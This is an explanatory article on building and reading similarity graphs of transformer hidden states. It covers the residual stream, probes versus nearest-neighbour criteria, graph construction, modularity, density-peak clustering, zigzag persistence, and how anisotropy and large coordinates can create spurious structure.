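# Similarity graphs of transformer activations: what they show about how attention and MLP layers change concepts

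## What does it mean for concepts to be close or separable inside a transformer?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and changes them step by step until they yield a prediction of what comes next. In a similarity graph of these activations, the nodes are tokens, words or prompts, and edges join those with similar vectors. Researchers build the graph at several depths in the network and compare the results, hoping to see where the network separates animals from vehicles, for example, or one sense of "bank" from another. What they find depends heavily on which vectors they compare and how they define separation.

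### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector called its embedding. From then on, the network has one vector, called the hidden state, for each token position at each depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

The network is a stack of blocks, and each block has two sublayers. The attention layer moves information between token positions. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately with a small neural network. Neither one replaces the hidden state. Each computes a vector and adds it:

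x′ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here x is the hidden state entering the block, x′ is the state between the two sublayers, and x_next is the state leaving the block. The notation does not show that Attn(x) at one position also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, or that each sublayer works on a copy of its input rescaled by layer normalisation.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the output of every earlier layer, and whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. They also point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour, so individual coordinates of the stream have no special significance. Rotation doesn't change distances and angles,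 which is a good reason to study those instead.

A researcher can measure the stream before a block (x), the stream between its two sublayers (x′), or the sublayer outputs, Attn(x) and MLP(x′), before they are added to the stream. A graph of x shows everything the block receives, including clusters that formed ten blocks earlier. Comparing x with x′ gives the net effect of one attention layer, and comparing x′ with x_next gives that of one MLP layer. A graph of the outputs shows only what one sublayer contributes, which may be small relative to the stream. If the stream vector has length 100 and the output has length 1, the outputs can form clear clusters while hardly any item in the stream changes its neighbours.

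A layer's output can also correct what an earlier layer wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the total contributions of different layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means perpendicular). When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the opposition isn't a coincidence of both layers responding to the same text. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern. In models that have it, the next block may remove part of what a graph shows at one depth, including material that forms a cluster among a layer's outputs.

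### From a concept to a set of vectors

Researchers decide what counts as a concept in a transformer by choosing which items to study. A concept may be one word in many sentences, a set of prompts on one subject, or a category that human annotators have marked. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used annotated categories such as part of speech and type of named entity in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They define a concept as a set of labelled tokens together with the few directions in hidden-state space that a linear classifier uses to tell the labels apart. They acknowledge that this is an operational definition.

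How separable a concept appears depends as much on the negative examples as on the positive ones. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) contains passages for 17 concepts. For seven, including hedging, the negative examples are the same passages with the telltale words removed or replaced. For the other ten, including academic tone, the negatives come from different sources. The six concepts that were almost perfectly separable are all among the ten, and the five hardest to separate are all among the seven. Hedging and causation may be fainter in the hidden states than academic tone, but comparing two versions of one text is also a much stricter test than comparing texts from different sources. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

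Each item then needs a single vector, but a passage of 400 tokens has 400 of them at every depth. In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "the bank of the river", the hidden state at "bank" contains no information from "river", so a graph of word tokens will miss a distinction that the final token could carry. The final token's state can draw on the whole text, but it is also sensitive to how the text happens to end. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, stripped closing punctuation before taking final-token vectors, and warn that cosine similarity reacts to minor formatting changes. Averaging over all tokens reduces this sensitivity but mixes vectors that had unequal amounts of context.

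This choice matters more for some concepts than for others. Agarwal tried 19 rules on three models and scored each by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive passage above a random negative one. The final token averaged 0.7640, and the best rule, a hierarchical one that combines windows of tokens, averaged 0.7799. The gap is small because concepts that are easy to classify under every rule dominate the average. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule led by 0.042 to 0.113.

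Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, got a different result for prompts. They tested whether a language model arranges image captions the way a vision model arranges the images, and found that averaging the prompt's tokens did no better than taking a single token near its end. Averaging the tokens the model *generated* in reply did better than any single generated token, and scored 0.410 on their measure of agreement, against 0.184 for the prompt tokens. The two studies don't really conflict, because a tone spreads over hundreds of tokens, whereas the content of a short caption is mostly complete by its last few words.

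### Measuring closeness

Two measures of closeness are in common use. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖a‖ is the length of a. It runs from −1 to 1. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

‖a − b‖ = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree about which raw hidden states are close. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have the highest possible cosine similarity but are 9 apart. If all vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so both measures rank neighbours identically. Layer normalisation is a reason to use cosine, since it removes most differences in length before a sublayer processes the hidden states. But the length of the residual stream also determines how far a newly added output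 can turn it, and cosine ignores length. Neither measure means much in isolation, partly because of anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions whatever the text.

### Three criteria of separability

Some researchers call two concepts separable when a linear classifier can tell them apart. This classifier, usually called a probe, computes w · h + b from a hidden state h and uses the sign to choose a concept, so the boundary between the concepts is flat. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. High accuracy can be misleading because the probe has thousands of coordinates to fit. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probes can reach high accuracy even on random labels, and that their scores vary with the training settings and the split of the data. A common remedy is to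 measure selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on a control task that gives each word a random label. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also computes selectivity for a small non-linear network and subtracts the linear probe's selectivity. A positive difference suggests that a curved boundary captures something a flat one misses.

Others check whether **nearest neighbours share a label**. For each item, they find the k nearest neighbours and compute the fraction with the same label. The average of this fraction over all items is the label overlap. This measure needs no training, and it suits similarity graphs best because their edges typically join near neighbours. Every coordinate can affect the result, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

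The strictest criterion is that **dense clusters match the labels**. An algorithm looks for dense regions separated by sparser ones, without seeing the labels. Researchers then compare its clusters with the labelled groups, often using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, corrected for chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

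A small example shows how much closeness and separability can differ. In it, each member of two classes, A and B, has 101 coordinates. The first coordinate is 0 for every A and 1 for every B. The other 100 are independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 in both classes.

The squared difference between two independent draws of such noise averages 10² + 10² = 200. Over 100 coordinates, the expected squared distance is therefore 20,000 between two members of one class and 20,001 between an A and a B. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) derived a formula for the chance that the truly nearer of two points is still nearer after noise is added. Here the difference between the two squared distances has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 3,464, so another A is closer to a given A than a B is about 50.01% of the time. Cosine similarity doesn't help,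 because the coordinate that two Bs share raises their cosine by about 0.0001, while the noise moves it by about 0.1. Clustering fails too, because typical points lie about 141 apart and the gap between the classes is 1.

Yet a classifier that ignores the noise and checks only whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 never makes a mistake. Training may not find that classifier unless it has enough data. With 101 labelled points or fewer, the noise coordinates alone allow a flat boundary that fits any labels, even random ones, and that boundary will be useless on new points.

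The classes in this example would have to be about 59 apart for neighbours to be informative. At that distance, the same-class point is nearer about 84% of the time. Vandaele and colleagues show that neighbours become random when the gap in squared distance grows more slowly than the square root of the number of dimensions, and reliable when it grows faster. Their theorem assumes independent noise in every coordinate. Hidden states don't meet this assumption, so the example shows one way a graph can fail but doesn't estimate how often real graphs fail.

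Conversely, if one concept forms a ring around another, neighbouring activations almost always share a label, but no flat boundary separates the two concepts.

These criteria also disagree on real networks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) applied them to image models, using 90,000 pictures from 300 classes. In iGPT, a transformer that learned from images without labels, 35% of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours at the 20th layer belonged to the same class, compared with about 0.3% by chance. Yet the adjusted Rand index for the same classes was essentially zero at every layer. The index also falls when one class is split across many clusters, so a score near zero doesn't rule out meaningful clusters. Most of iGPT's middle-sized clusters were over 95% pure on the coarser division into animals and objects.

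In ResNet152, an older convolutional network, the probe's accuracy climbed almost steadily with depth, but label overlap among neighbours changed abruptly. It reached only 0.10 by layer 142, then rose to 0.72 over the last few layers.

### Present, made and used

Suppose a graph at layer 20 shows two concepts in two neat groups. Saying that the model "separates the concepts at layer 20" combines three claims: that the grouping is present, that layer 20 produced it, and that the model uses it.

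The graph directly supports the claim that the structure is present, provided the groups differ only in the concept. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell deductive, inductive and abductive questions apart in the hidden states of Qwen3-14B and got 100% accuracy at layer 32. But each type of question came from its own benchmark, and a probe for the benchmark's name also scored 100%. When they removed from the hidden states whatever the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict, accuracy fell to chance. It had to fall, because the benchmark's name corresponds exactly to the question type in their data, so removing one removes the other. The three groups are certainly separable, but the experiment can't show that none of the separation comes from reasoning.

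A cluster found at layer 20 may have formed at layer 3, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added. Evidence about what a layer did therefore requires measurements of the stream before and after it, and preferably of the layer's output as well. Even when a cluster is new at one position, attention may have copied it from another. An MLP layer cannot do this, because it computes its output only from what is already at the same position.

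A similarity graph cannot establish that the model uses a separation between concepts, because making the graph doesn't involve changing the activations and observing the effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran that kind of test on an image transformer that counts objects. They copied hidden states from a run on one picture into a run on another, a technique called activation patching. In the middle layers, swapping the hidden states of image patches containing objects changed the model's answer, even though probes read the count from them much less accurately than in the final layers. In the final layers, probes read the count from those patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping their hidden states no longer changed the answer.

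Language models show a similar mismatch. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of learned directions. Only about 12% of the directions with the most weight in a truth probe were also among those to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared directions flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing directions that ranked highly only in the probe flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%. Over five resamplings the gap was smaller, with the shared directions flipping 10.5% of answers and the probe-only directions 5.9%, still well above random. The probe's directions therefore do affect the model's behaviour, but they are a poor guide to which directions affect it most.

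Interventions also need controls. The most common intervention is ablation, which removes a component and measures the effect. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated the attention heads and MLP layers that seemed most important for one task, then compared the effect with that of ablating components chosen for other tasks. Ablating a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' components under one selection method, and by 5.4 points more under another. A component may therefore be important to the model without being specific to the concept being studied.

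## How is a similarity graph built and read?

To build a similarity graph, researchers choose the items to use as nodes, collect one vector per item at each depth, compute the similarity of every pair of vectors, and keep some of the pairs as edges. The last step discards the most, since 1,000 items form 499,500 pairs and a typical graph keeps a few thousand of them.

A hypothetical example with six words illustrates the procedure. Each word has a single coordinate, so a layer is an arrangement of points on a line. A researcher has measured the words at two depths, layer A and layer B.

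| Word | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | hammer, dog | 0 | dog, horse |
| hammer | 1.1 | cat, dog | 10 | saw, drill |
| dog | 2.3 | hammer, saw | 1 | cat, horse |
| saw | 3.6 | dog, horse | 11 | hammer, drill |
| horse | 5.0 | saw, drill | 2.5 | dog, cat |
| drill | 6.5 | horse, saw | 12.5 | saw, hammer |

In layer A, animals and tools alternate along the line. In layer B, the animals are at one end and the tools at the other, with a gap of 7.5 between horse and hammer.

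### Choosing nodes and vectors

Real graphs have hundreds or thousands of nodes. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) uses 9,181 multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects and represents each question by the final token's hidden state. It includes at most 200 questions per subject because the largest subject has about 1,500, which could fill many neighbourhoods by sheer numbers. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the tokens of a single text as nodes, so each graph describes how a model arranges one passage.

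The two groups also measured at different points, Sakajo and colleagues using the residual stream as it leaves each block and Doimo and colleagues using the hidden state just after the normalisation layer that opens each block. Normalisation removes most differences in vector length, so this choice alone can change which items are neighbours in Euclidean distance, even in the same model.

### Which pairs become edges

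A k-nearest-neighbour graph joins each item to the k items closest to it. The relation can be one-sided. In layer A, dog is one of cat's two nearest neighbours, but cat isn't one of dog's, because hammer and saw are closer to dog. To get an undirected graph, researchers usually keep an edge if either item is among the other's neighbours. A stricter version, the mutual graph, keeps an edge only if each item is among the other's neighbours. In layer A, the usual rule gives seven edges. The mutual rule gives five, because it removes cat–dog and saw–drill, the only edges that join words of the same kind.

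These graphs preserve the ranking of distances but not their sizes. Moving the tools in layer B a thousand units further away wouldn't change any edges. An outlier also gets k neighbours, however far it is from the other points.

A threshold graph joins two items when their similarity exceeds a fixed value, or when their distance falls below one. Every edge therefore reflects the same minimum similarity, but a single threshold has to suit all the points, however densely they are packed. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) illustrates the problem with two dense crescents and a looser round cloud. At a radius of 0.3, points within one crescent are tightly connected, while points in the round cloud have hardly any edges. A k-nearest-neighbour graph connects points at both densities, though it also joins points in the sparse cloud to a neighbouring crescent. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour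 graph tends to connect points within regions of similar density without joining regions of different density. Von Luxburg recommends the ordinary k-nearest-neighbour graph as a first choice and acknowledges that the rules of thumb for choosing k or a threshold have no firm theoretical basis.

One rule of thumb is to use the smallest threshold distance that connects the whole graph. This distance equals the longest edge of the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that connects all items with the least total length. In the example, it is 1.5 for layer A and 7.5 for layer B. A few outliers can raise the threshold enough to add many edges between items that are already connected. Pranjić, Koloski and colleagues (2026) show this in *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts*, using 7,532 newsgroup posts that they turned into vectors with a small sentence-embedding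 model. With the threshold 5% below the connecting value, the graph had 636,040 edges and left out two posts. At the connecting value, it had 1,009,318 edges, and nearly all of the roughly 373,000 extra edges were between posts that were already connected. Raising the threshold another 5% added over 600,000 more edges. The k-nearest-neighbour graph became connected at k = 5, with less than 3% as many edges as the connected threshold graph.

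Distance thresholds also make layers hard to compare, because the scale of the residual stream changes from layer to layer. The same threshold can produce a dense graph at one layer and an almost empty one at another. A fixed k gives graphs of roughly equal size at every layer, which is probably why most work on transformers uses it.

A spanning tree keeps the fewest edges, n − 1 for n items, and has no closed loops. Sakajo and colleagues define the similarity of two tokens as 1 / (1 + ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖) and look for the tree with the greatest total similarity whose edges run only from earlier tokens to later ones. They prove that this tree links each token to the most similar token before it. They chose trees because arbitrary graphs are hard to interpret. However, a tree drops a second-best match even if it was almost as good as the best, and because a tree connects everything, its shape can't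 show that two groups are separate. In the six-word example, the minimum spanning tree is a chain of five edges in both layers, and only the length of the horse–hammer edge shows the gap in layer B.

To guarantee a connected graph, Pranjić and colleagues add documents one at a time and link each to its k nearest neighbors among those already present. With k = 1, this is the same rule that *StructLens* applies to tokens. But documents have no natural order, unlike the tokens of a text, so shuffling them can change the graph.

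### Neighbourhood overlap and label overlap

Neighbourhood overlap compares two sets of vectors for the same items. If Nᴬ(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in layer A, and Nᴮ(i) the same for layer B, then

neighbourhood overlap = (1/N) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

where N is the number of items and the vertical bars count the shared neighbours. Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues (2022), in *DADApy*, a software package for this kind of analysis, treat an overlap of 1 as effective equivalence and 0 as complete independence, provided k is much smaller than N. In the example, cat keeps dog as a neighbour, drill keeps saw, and the other four words keep nothing. The overlap is (½ + ½) / 6 = 1/6, which is below the 2/5 that random neighbours would give among so few words.

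Label overlap compares neighbours with labels instead:

label overlap = (1/N) Σᵢ (number of i's k nearest neighbours that share i's label) / k

The overlap with the labels rises from 1/6 in layer A to 1 in layer B. The overlap between the two layers is also 1/6, because each word's neighbours in layer B are exactly the other words with its label, so comparing layer A with layer B is the same as comparing it with the labels. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) defines label overlap similarly, treating the labels as a second graph in which every item is joined to all others of its class. A layer's graph can also be compared with data from outside the network. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares the neighbours of words in hidden states with their neighbours in behavioural data and in an older language model,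 BERT.

A smaller k makes the comparison more local. *From Associations to Activations* tries six values from 5 to 200. Valeriani and colleagues used 10 for proteins and 30 for images, and found that the trend across layers was similar at other values. Label overlap can't reach 1 if k is larger than the number of other items with the same label. They kept protein families with at least ten members, and in a family of exactly ten, each protein has only nine relatives, so its label overlap at k = 10 can't exceed 0.9.

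Both overlaps treat a neighbour that slips from 10th place to 11th the same as one that moves far away. Glielmo and colleagues describe the information imbalance, a measure that retains more detail about neighbour ranks. To calculate it, one finds each item's nearest neighbour in layer A, looks up that neighbour's rank in layer B, averages the ranks over all items and multiplies by 2/N. A value near 0 means that closeness in A predicts closeness in B. The calculation from B to A can give a different value, so the measure can show that one layer contains another's neighbour information and more.

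### Modularity and Dirichlet energy

Modularity scores a division of a graph into groups. Counting the edges between groups won't do, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out, because putting every node into one group leaves no edges between groups at all. Modularity therefore compares the edges inside groups with the number expected if edges fell at random among nodes that keep their degrees (their numbers of edges):

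Q = Σ_c [ L_c / m − (d_c / 2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, L_c is the number of edges inside group c, and d_c is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in c. *Modularity of the ABCD Random Graph Model with Community Structure* (2022) calls the first term the edge contribution and the second the degree tax.

With k = 2, layer B's undirected graph consists of two separate triangles, one of animals and one of tools. Each triangle contains 3 of the 6 edges and accounts for 6 of the total degree of 12, so it contributes 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to Q, and the two together give Q = 0.5. In layer A, each label group contains one of the seven edges, and Q = 2/7 − 1/2 ≈ −0.21.

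But if nobody supplied the labels, an algorithm could search layer A's graph for the division with the highest modularity. It would return cat, hammer and dog against saw, horse and drill, because layer A's graph also contains two triangles, joined by a single edge (dog–saw). This division scores 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36, even though the words in layer A are almost evenly spaced and nothing about them suggests two groups. Points along a line connect only to nearby points, so dividing the line in the middle cuts few edges. A positive score for groups an algorithm found is therefore much weaker evidence than the same score for groups the researcher fixed beforehand.

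The groups may not be stable either. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies modularity to a different kind of graph, in which the nodes are GPT-2's attention heads and the edges are communication channels between them. Ten runs of one algorithm from different random seeds gave similar modularities, between 0.264 and 0.285, but the groupings varied more. Their adjusted Rand index against the first run averaged 0.84 and fell as low as 0.67.

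Dirichlet energy takes a graph as given and asks whether linked items have similar vectors:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over the edges i–j

The graph usually comes from outside the layer, for example from labels or from a structure described in the prompt. With the two triangles of layer B as the fixed graph, the energy of the six words is 81.4 in layer A and 19 in layer B. This drop alone doesn't show that the words changed neighbours, because energy also depends on scale. Dividing every position in layer A by ten lowers its energy to 0.81 without changing any word's neighbours.

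Energy is also zero when all vectors coincide. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*), who used energy to test whether a model picks up a graph from its prompt, addressed this by repeating the analysis on standardised vectors, with the mean removed and the variance equalised. The results were similar but noisier. In the six-word example, standardising gives an energy of 16.5 for layer A and 0.73 for layer B. Standardising doesn't remove every ambiguity, because energy ignores pairs without an edge. Von Luxburg shows that energy is zero exactly when vectors are constant within each connected piece of the graph. For a graph of two separate triangles, energy before standardising is therefore zero whether each triangle's vectors sit at their own point or all six vectors sit at the same one.

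### Density-peak clustering

Clustering by modularity can split points that are spread evenly along a line. Density-peak clustering is stricter because it requires sparser regions between clusters, and it doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. The version that Doimo and colleagues applied to language models comes from *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering* (d'Errico, Facco and colleagues, 2018).

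The procedure begins with the **intrinsic dimension**, the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, which is usually far below the number that a hidden state has. The simplest estimator uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each item to its two nearest neighbours. If density is roughly constant nearby, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows a distribution that depends only on the dimension d:

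p(μ) = d · μ^−(d+1), which gives the estimate d = N / Σᵢ ln μᵢ

The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension, but only about 7% further in ten dimensions. Doimo and colleagues instead compared the 16th and 32nd neighbours, a range where their estimate levelled off.

Next comes the density around each item:

ρᵢ = k / (N · ω_d · rᵢ^d)

where rᵢ is now the distance to the k-th neighbour and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The exponent is the reason for estimating the dimension first. Doubling rᵢ divides the density by 1,024 if d is 10. If one used all 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state, it would divide the density by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

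An item is a provisional peak if it is denser than all its k neighbours and isn't a neighbour of any denser item. Every other item joins the cluster of its nearest denser item. The algorithm then finds the densest item on the border between each pair of adjoining clusters. This item is called the saddle point, and it is like the highest pass between two mountains.

Finite samples always produce some accidental peaks, so the last step merges two clusters if the peak of one hardly rises above the saddle:

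ln ρ_peak − ln ρ_saddle < Z · (σ_peak + σ_saddle)

Each σ is the estimated error of a log density, and Z sets how large the difference in log density between a peak and its saddle must be, relative to these errors, for the peak to stay separate. The error formula from d'Errico and colleagues gives a σ of about 0.52 for an estimate based on 16 neighbours. At Z = 1.6, a common setting, a peak must be about 5.4 times as dense as its saddle to stay separate. With 100 neighbours, the required ratio falls to about 1.9.

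To score the resulting clusters against labels with the adjusted Rand index, let a be the number of pairs of items that both groupings put together and b the number that both keep apart. If T is the total number of pairs and n_c is the value of a + b expected by chance, then

ARI = (a + b − n_c) / (T − n_c)

The misleading halves of layer A agree with the labels on 7 of the 15 pairs of words, with 2 pairs together in both and 5 apart in both. The expected agreement by chance is 7.8 pairs, so the index is (7 − 7.8) / (15 − 7.8) ≈ −0.11. For the two triangles of layer B, the index is 1.

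The setting of Z matters most when the peaks are weak. Doimo and colleagues varied it on exam questions in Llama 3 8B. With five worked examples in the prompt, raising Z from 0 to 4 cut the number of clusters from 110 to 57, while the index comparing clusters with subjects stayed high (0.72 and 0.81). Without examples, the same change cut the clusters from 70 to 13 and the index from 0.28 to 0.02. They also warn that density estimates are reliable only up to about 15 to 20 dimensions. Their hidden states ranged from 4 to 22, so the estimates are less reliable for layers at the top of that range.

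### Zigzag persistence

All these measures describe one layer or compare two. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues follow features of the graph through all the layers. They build a k-nearest-neighbour graph at every layer and fill in each triangle whose three edges are present, each tetrahedron whose six edges are present, and so on in higher dimensions. They then insert an intersection between every two adjacent layers, which contains only the edges and filled shapes that both layers share. The method is called zigzag persistence because it alternates between layers and intersections.

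An algorithm then records where each feature appears (its birth) and where it disappears (its death). The simplest features are connected pieces. The next simplest are loops, which are closed chains of edges that filled triangles don't cover. For example, four items joined in a square with no diagonals form a loop. In the six-word example, layer A's graph is a single piece. The intersection keeps only the cat–dog and saw–drill edges, so it has four pieces, two pairs and two single words. Layer B has two pieces. The record shows one piece that lasts through both layers and a second that is born at layer B. There are no loops, because every closed chain in these graphs is a filled triangle.

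Gardinazzi and colleagues summarise such records with the share of loops at one layer that persist through every layer up to a later one. Neighbourhood overlap does not require this continuity. In a small demonstration with k = 2, they gave Mistral 7B twelve prompts that differed only in the month named. The vectors at the month tokens formed a loop at layer 5 that lasted until layer 14.

A feature can be long-lived even if the same items don't stay neighbours throughout, because a loop can gradually exchange its members and still count as one loop. The method also ignores actual distances, because its graphs don't record them. With k above about 6, the entire graph was usually connected, so counting its pieces was uninformative. The main results concern loops at k = 4, the value that produced the most holes. As a check, Gardinazzi and colleagues deleted all edges shorter than a cutoff and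 recomputed persistence. The curves kept their general shape, which suggests that the results don't depend on very short edges.

### The layers in between

Suppose that layers A and B are four blocks apart. The two measurements show that the words regrouped somewhere between them, but are consistent with many different paths. In one, every word moves in a straight line from its old position to its new one and covers a quarter of the distance in each block. Label overlap still rises unevenly, from 1/6 to 1/3, 5/6, 1 and 1, with more than half of the rise in the second block and none in the last. This happens because edges link nearest neighbours, so an edge changes only when one word becomes closer than another. The change in label overlap across a block therefore doesn't show how far that block moved the words.

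In another history, the words don't move until the fourth block, which makes the whole move. The values at A and B are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the two cases requires measurements at the blocks between A and B.

Overlaps between consecutive layers also only loosely constrain the overlap between distant layers. The share of neighbours lost between A and B can't exceed the sum of the shares lost at each step. Ten steps with an overlap of 0.9 each could therefore replace every neighbour, or they could swap the same tenth of the neighbours back and forth and end with the original set. To distinguish gradual change from such back-and-forth, researchers need the overlap between distant layers as well as adjacent ones.

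## When does the similarity measure itself create the structure?

Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and those of two unrelated tokens can have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If this baseline similarity changes from layer to layer, a graph can gain thousands of edges even though the items' relative arrangement stays the same.

### How a shared offset raises every cosine

The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1. Adding (0, 10) to both gives (1, 10) and (−1, 10). Their dot product is −1 + 100 = 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. The distance between them is still 2.

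The same thing happens to a whole cloud of hidden states that share an offset m. Suppose each state is m plus an individual part of length r, perpendicular to m. If c is the cosine between two items' individual parts, and s is ‖m‖²/r², then

cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) = (s + c) / (s + 1)

In a threshold graph with a cutoff of 0.81, two items therefore get an edge when c exceeds 0.81 − 0.19s. A longer offset makes this condition easier to meet:

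| Length of offset ÷ length of individual part | Cosine of two unrelated items (c = 0) | Value of c needed for an edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | above 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | above 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.80 | above 0.05 |
| 3.1 | 0.91 | any value |

If the offset doubles from one to two between layers, items that were far too dissimilar for an edge will get one, even though their individual parts haven't changed. At an offset of 3.1, the graph is complete. The order of the similarities stays the same throughout, so a k-nearest-neighbour graph would be identical for every row of the table. Real hidden states meet these assumptions only roughly, because their individual parts differ in length and aren't exactly perpendicular to the offset.

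Offsets of this size are common. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured the average cosine between random pairs of hidden states in 21 language models. At the layers where each model mixed languages most, this average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. By the formula above, 0.99 corresponds to an offset about ten times as long as the individual parts, as in the example with (0, 10).

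### A few very large coordinates

Much of this anisotropy comes from a few coordinates with very large values. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared sentence vectors from 19 models. In GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 41% of the variance, and random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. The average cosine can also be high without a dominant coordinate. In multilingual-E5-large, a model trained to produce sentence vectors, random pairs averaged 0.707, although no coordinate accounted for more than 0.2% of the variance.

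A coordinate that is large and constant adds to the shared offset, while one that is large and variable dominates the differences between items in both Euclidean distance and cosine. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls such coordinates rogue dimensions and shows that they often respond to full stops or to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, regardless of which tokens they were. The average for tokens elsewhere was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. A token graph that includes first positions will therefore contain a very tight cluster unrelated to meaning.

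These values can appear abruptly. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in LLaMA2-7B they emerge in layer 2, remain almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), once a token has a massive activation, its hidden state keeps nearly the same length and direction through the following layers, and across different inputs. A cluster of such tokens could therefore persist through most of the network because later layers barely change their hidden states.

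The baseline cosine between random pairs also varies with depth. In four of the five model families Holmström and colleagues examined, it rose quickly after the input, stayed high for most of the network and dropped sharply in the last two layers. The fifth family, XGLM, was less regular, and in one of its models the cosine dipped to 0.57 halfway through. So the same cosine threshold can be strict near the input, loose in the middle and strict again near the output.

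### Six degrees of separation in a token graph

In *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, Sayeedi (2026) applied the same threshold to several layers and interpreted the result as a change in how models organise concepts. The title refers to the idea that a short chain of acquaintances links any two people. Network scientists call a network "small-world" if it combines such short paths with dense local clustering.

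Sayeedi took 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 150 to 300 tokens and built a threshold graph of the tokens in each, using cosine similarity. A separate embedding model picked two "anchors" in each passage, which were the least similar pair of words at least 20 tokens apart. Sayeedi then checked whether any path connected the anchors and counted its steps. At a threshold of 0.81, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave these results:

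| Layer | Anchor pairs connected | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | – |
| 12 | 0.8% | – |
| 16 | 12.3% | 7.91 |
| 22 | 44.7% | 5.62 |
| 24 | 92.4% | 3.42 |

Sayeedi concludes that deep layers undergo a "phase transition" into a small-world network, which lets the model link distant ideas in a few steps.

A growing offset could produce the same table. Sayeedi cites earlier work showing that hidden states become more anisotropic with depth, but reports neither centred similarities nor a baseline for random pairs. In the same model, Parupudi found an average cosine of 0.753 between the final-token vectors of unrelated sentences, so 0.81 may not be far above the baseline. This doesn't show that an offset caused the rise. In Qwen3, a newer model family, the baseline is already high in early layers, and if the same were true of Qwen2.5-1.5B, most anchors should have been connected well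 before layer 16. Measuring the average cosine of random token pairs at each layer, on the same passages, would help settle the question.

The short paths are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Sayeedi doesn't compare them with a null model. In a random graph of 250 nodes with an average of five edges each, about 99% of pairs are connected by some path, and a typical path has about ln 250 / ln 5 ≈ 3.4 steps, so paths of under six steps need no semantic explanation. Permutation tests could provide a baseline closer to the real data. Sayeedi also doesn't report local clustering, which is half of the definition of a small-world network.

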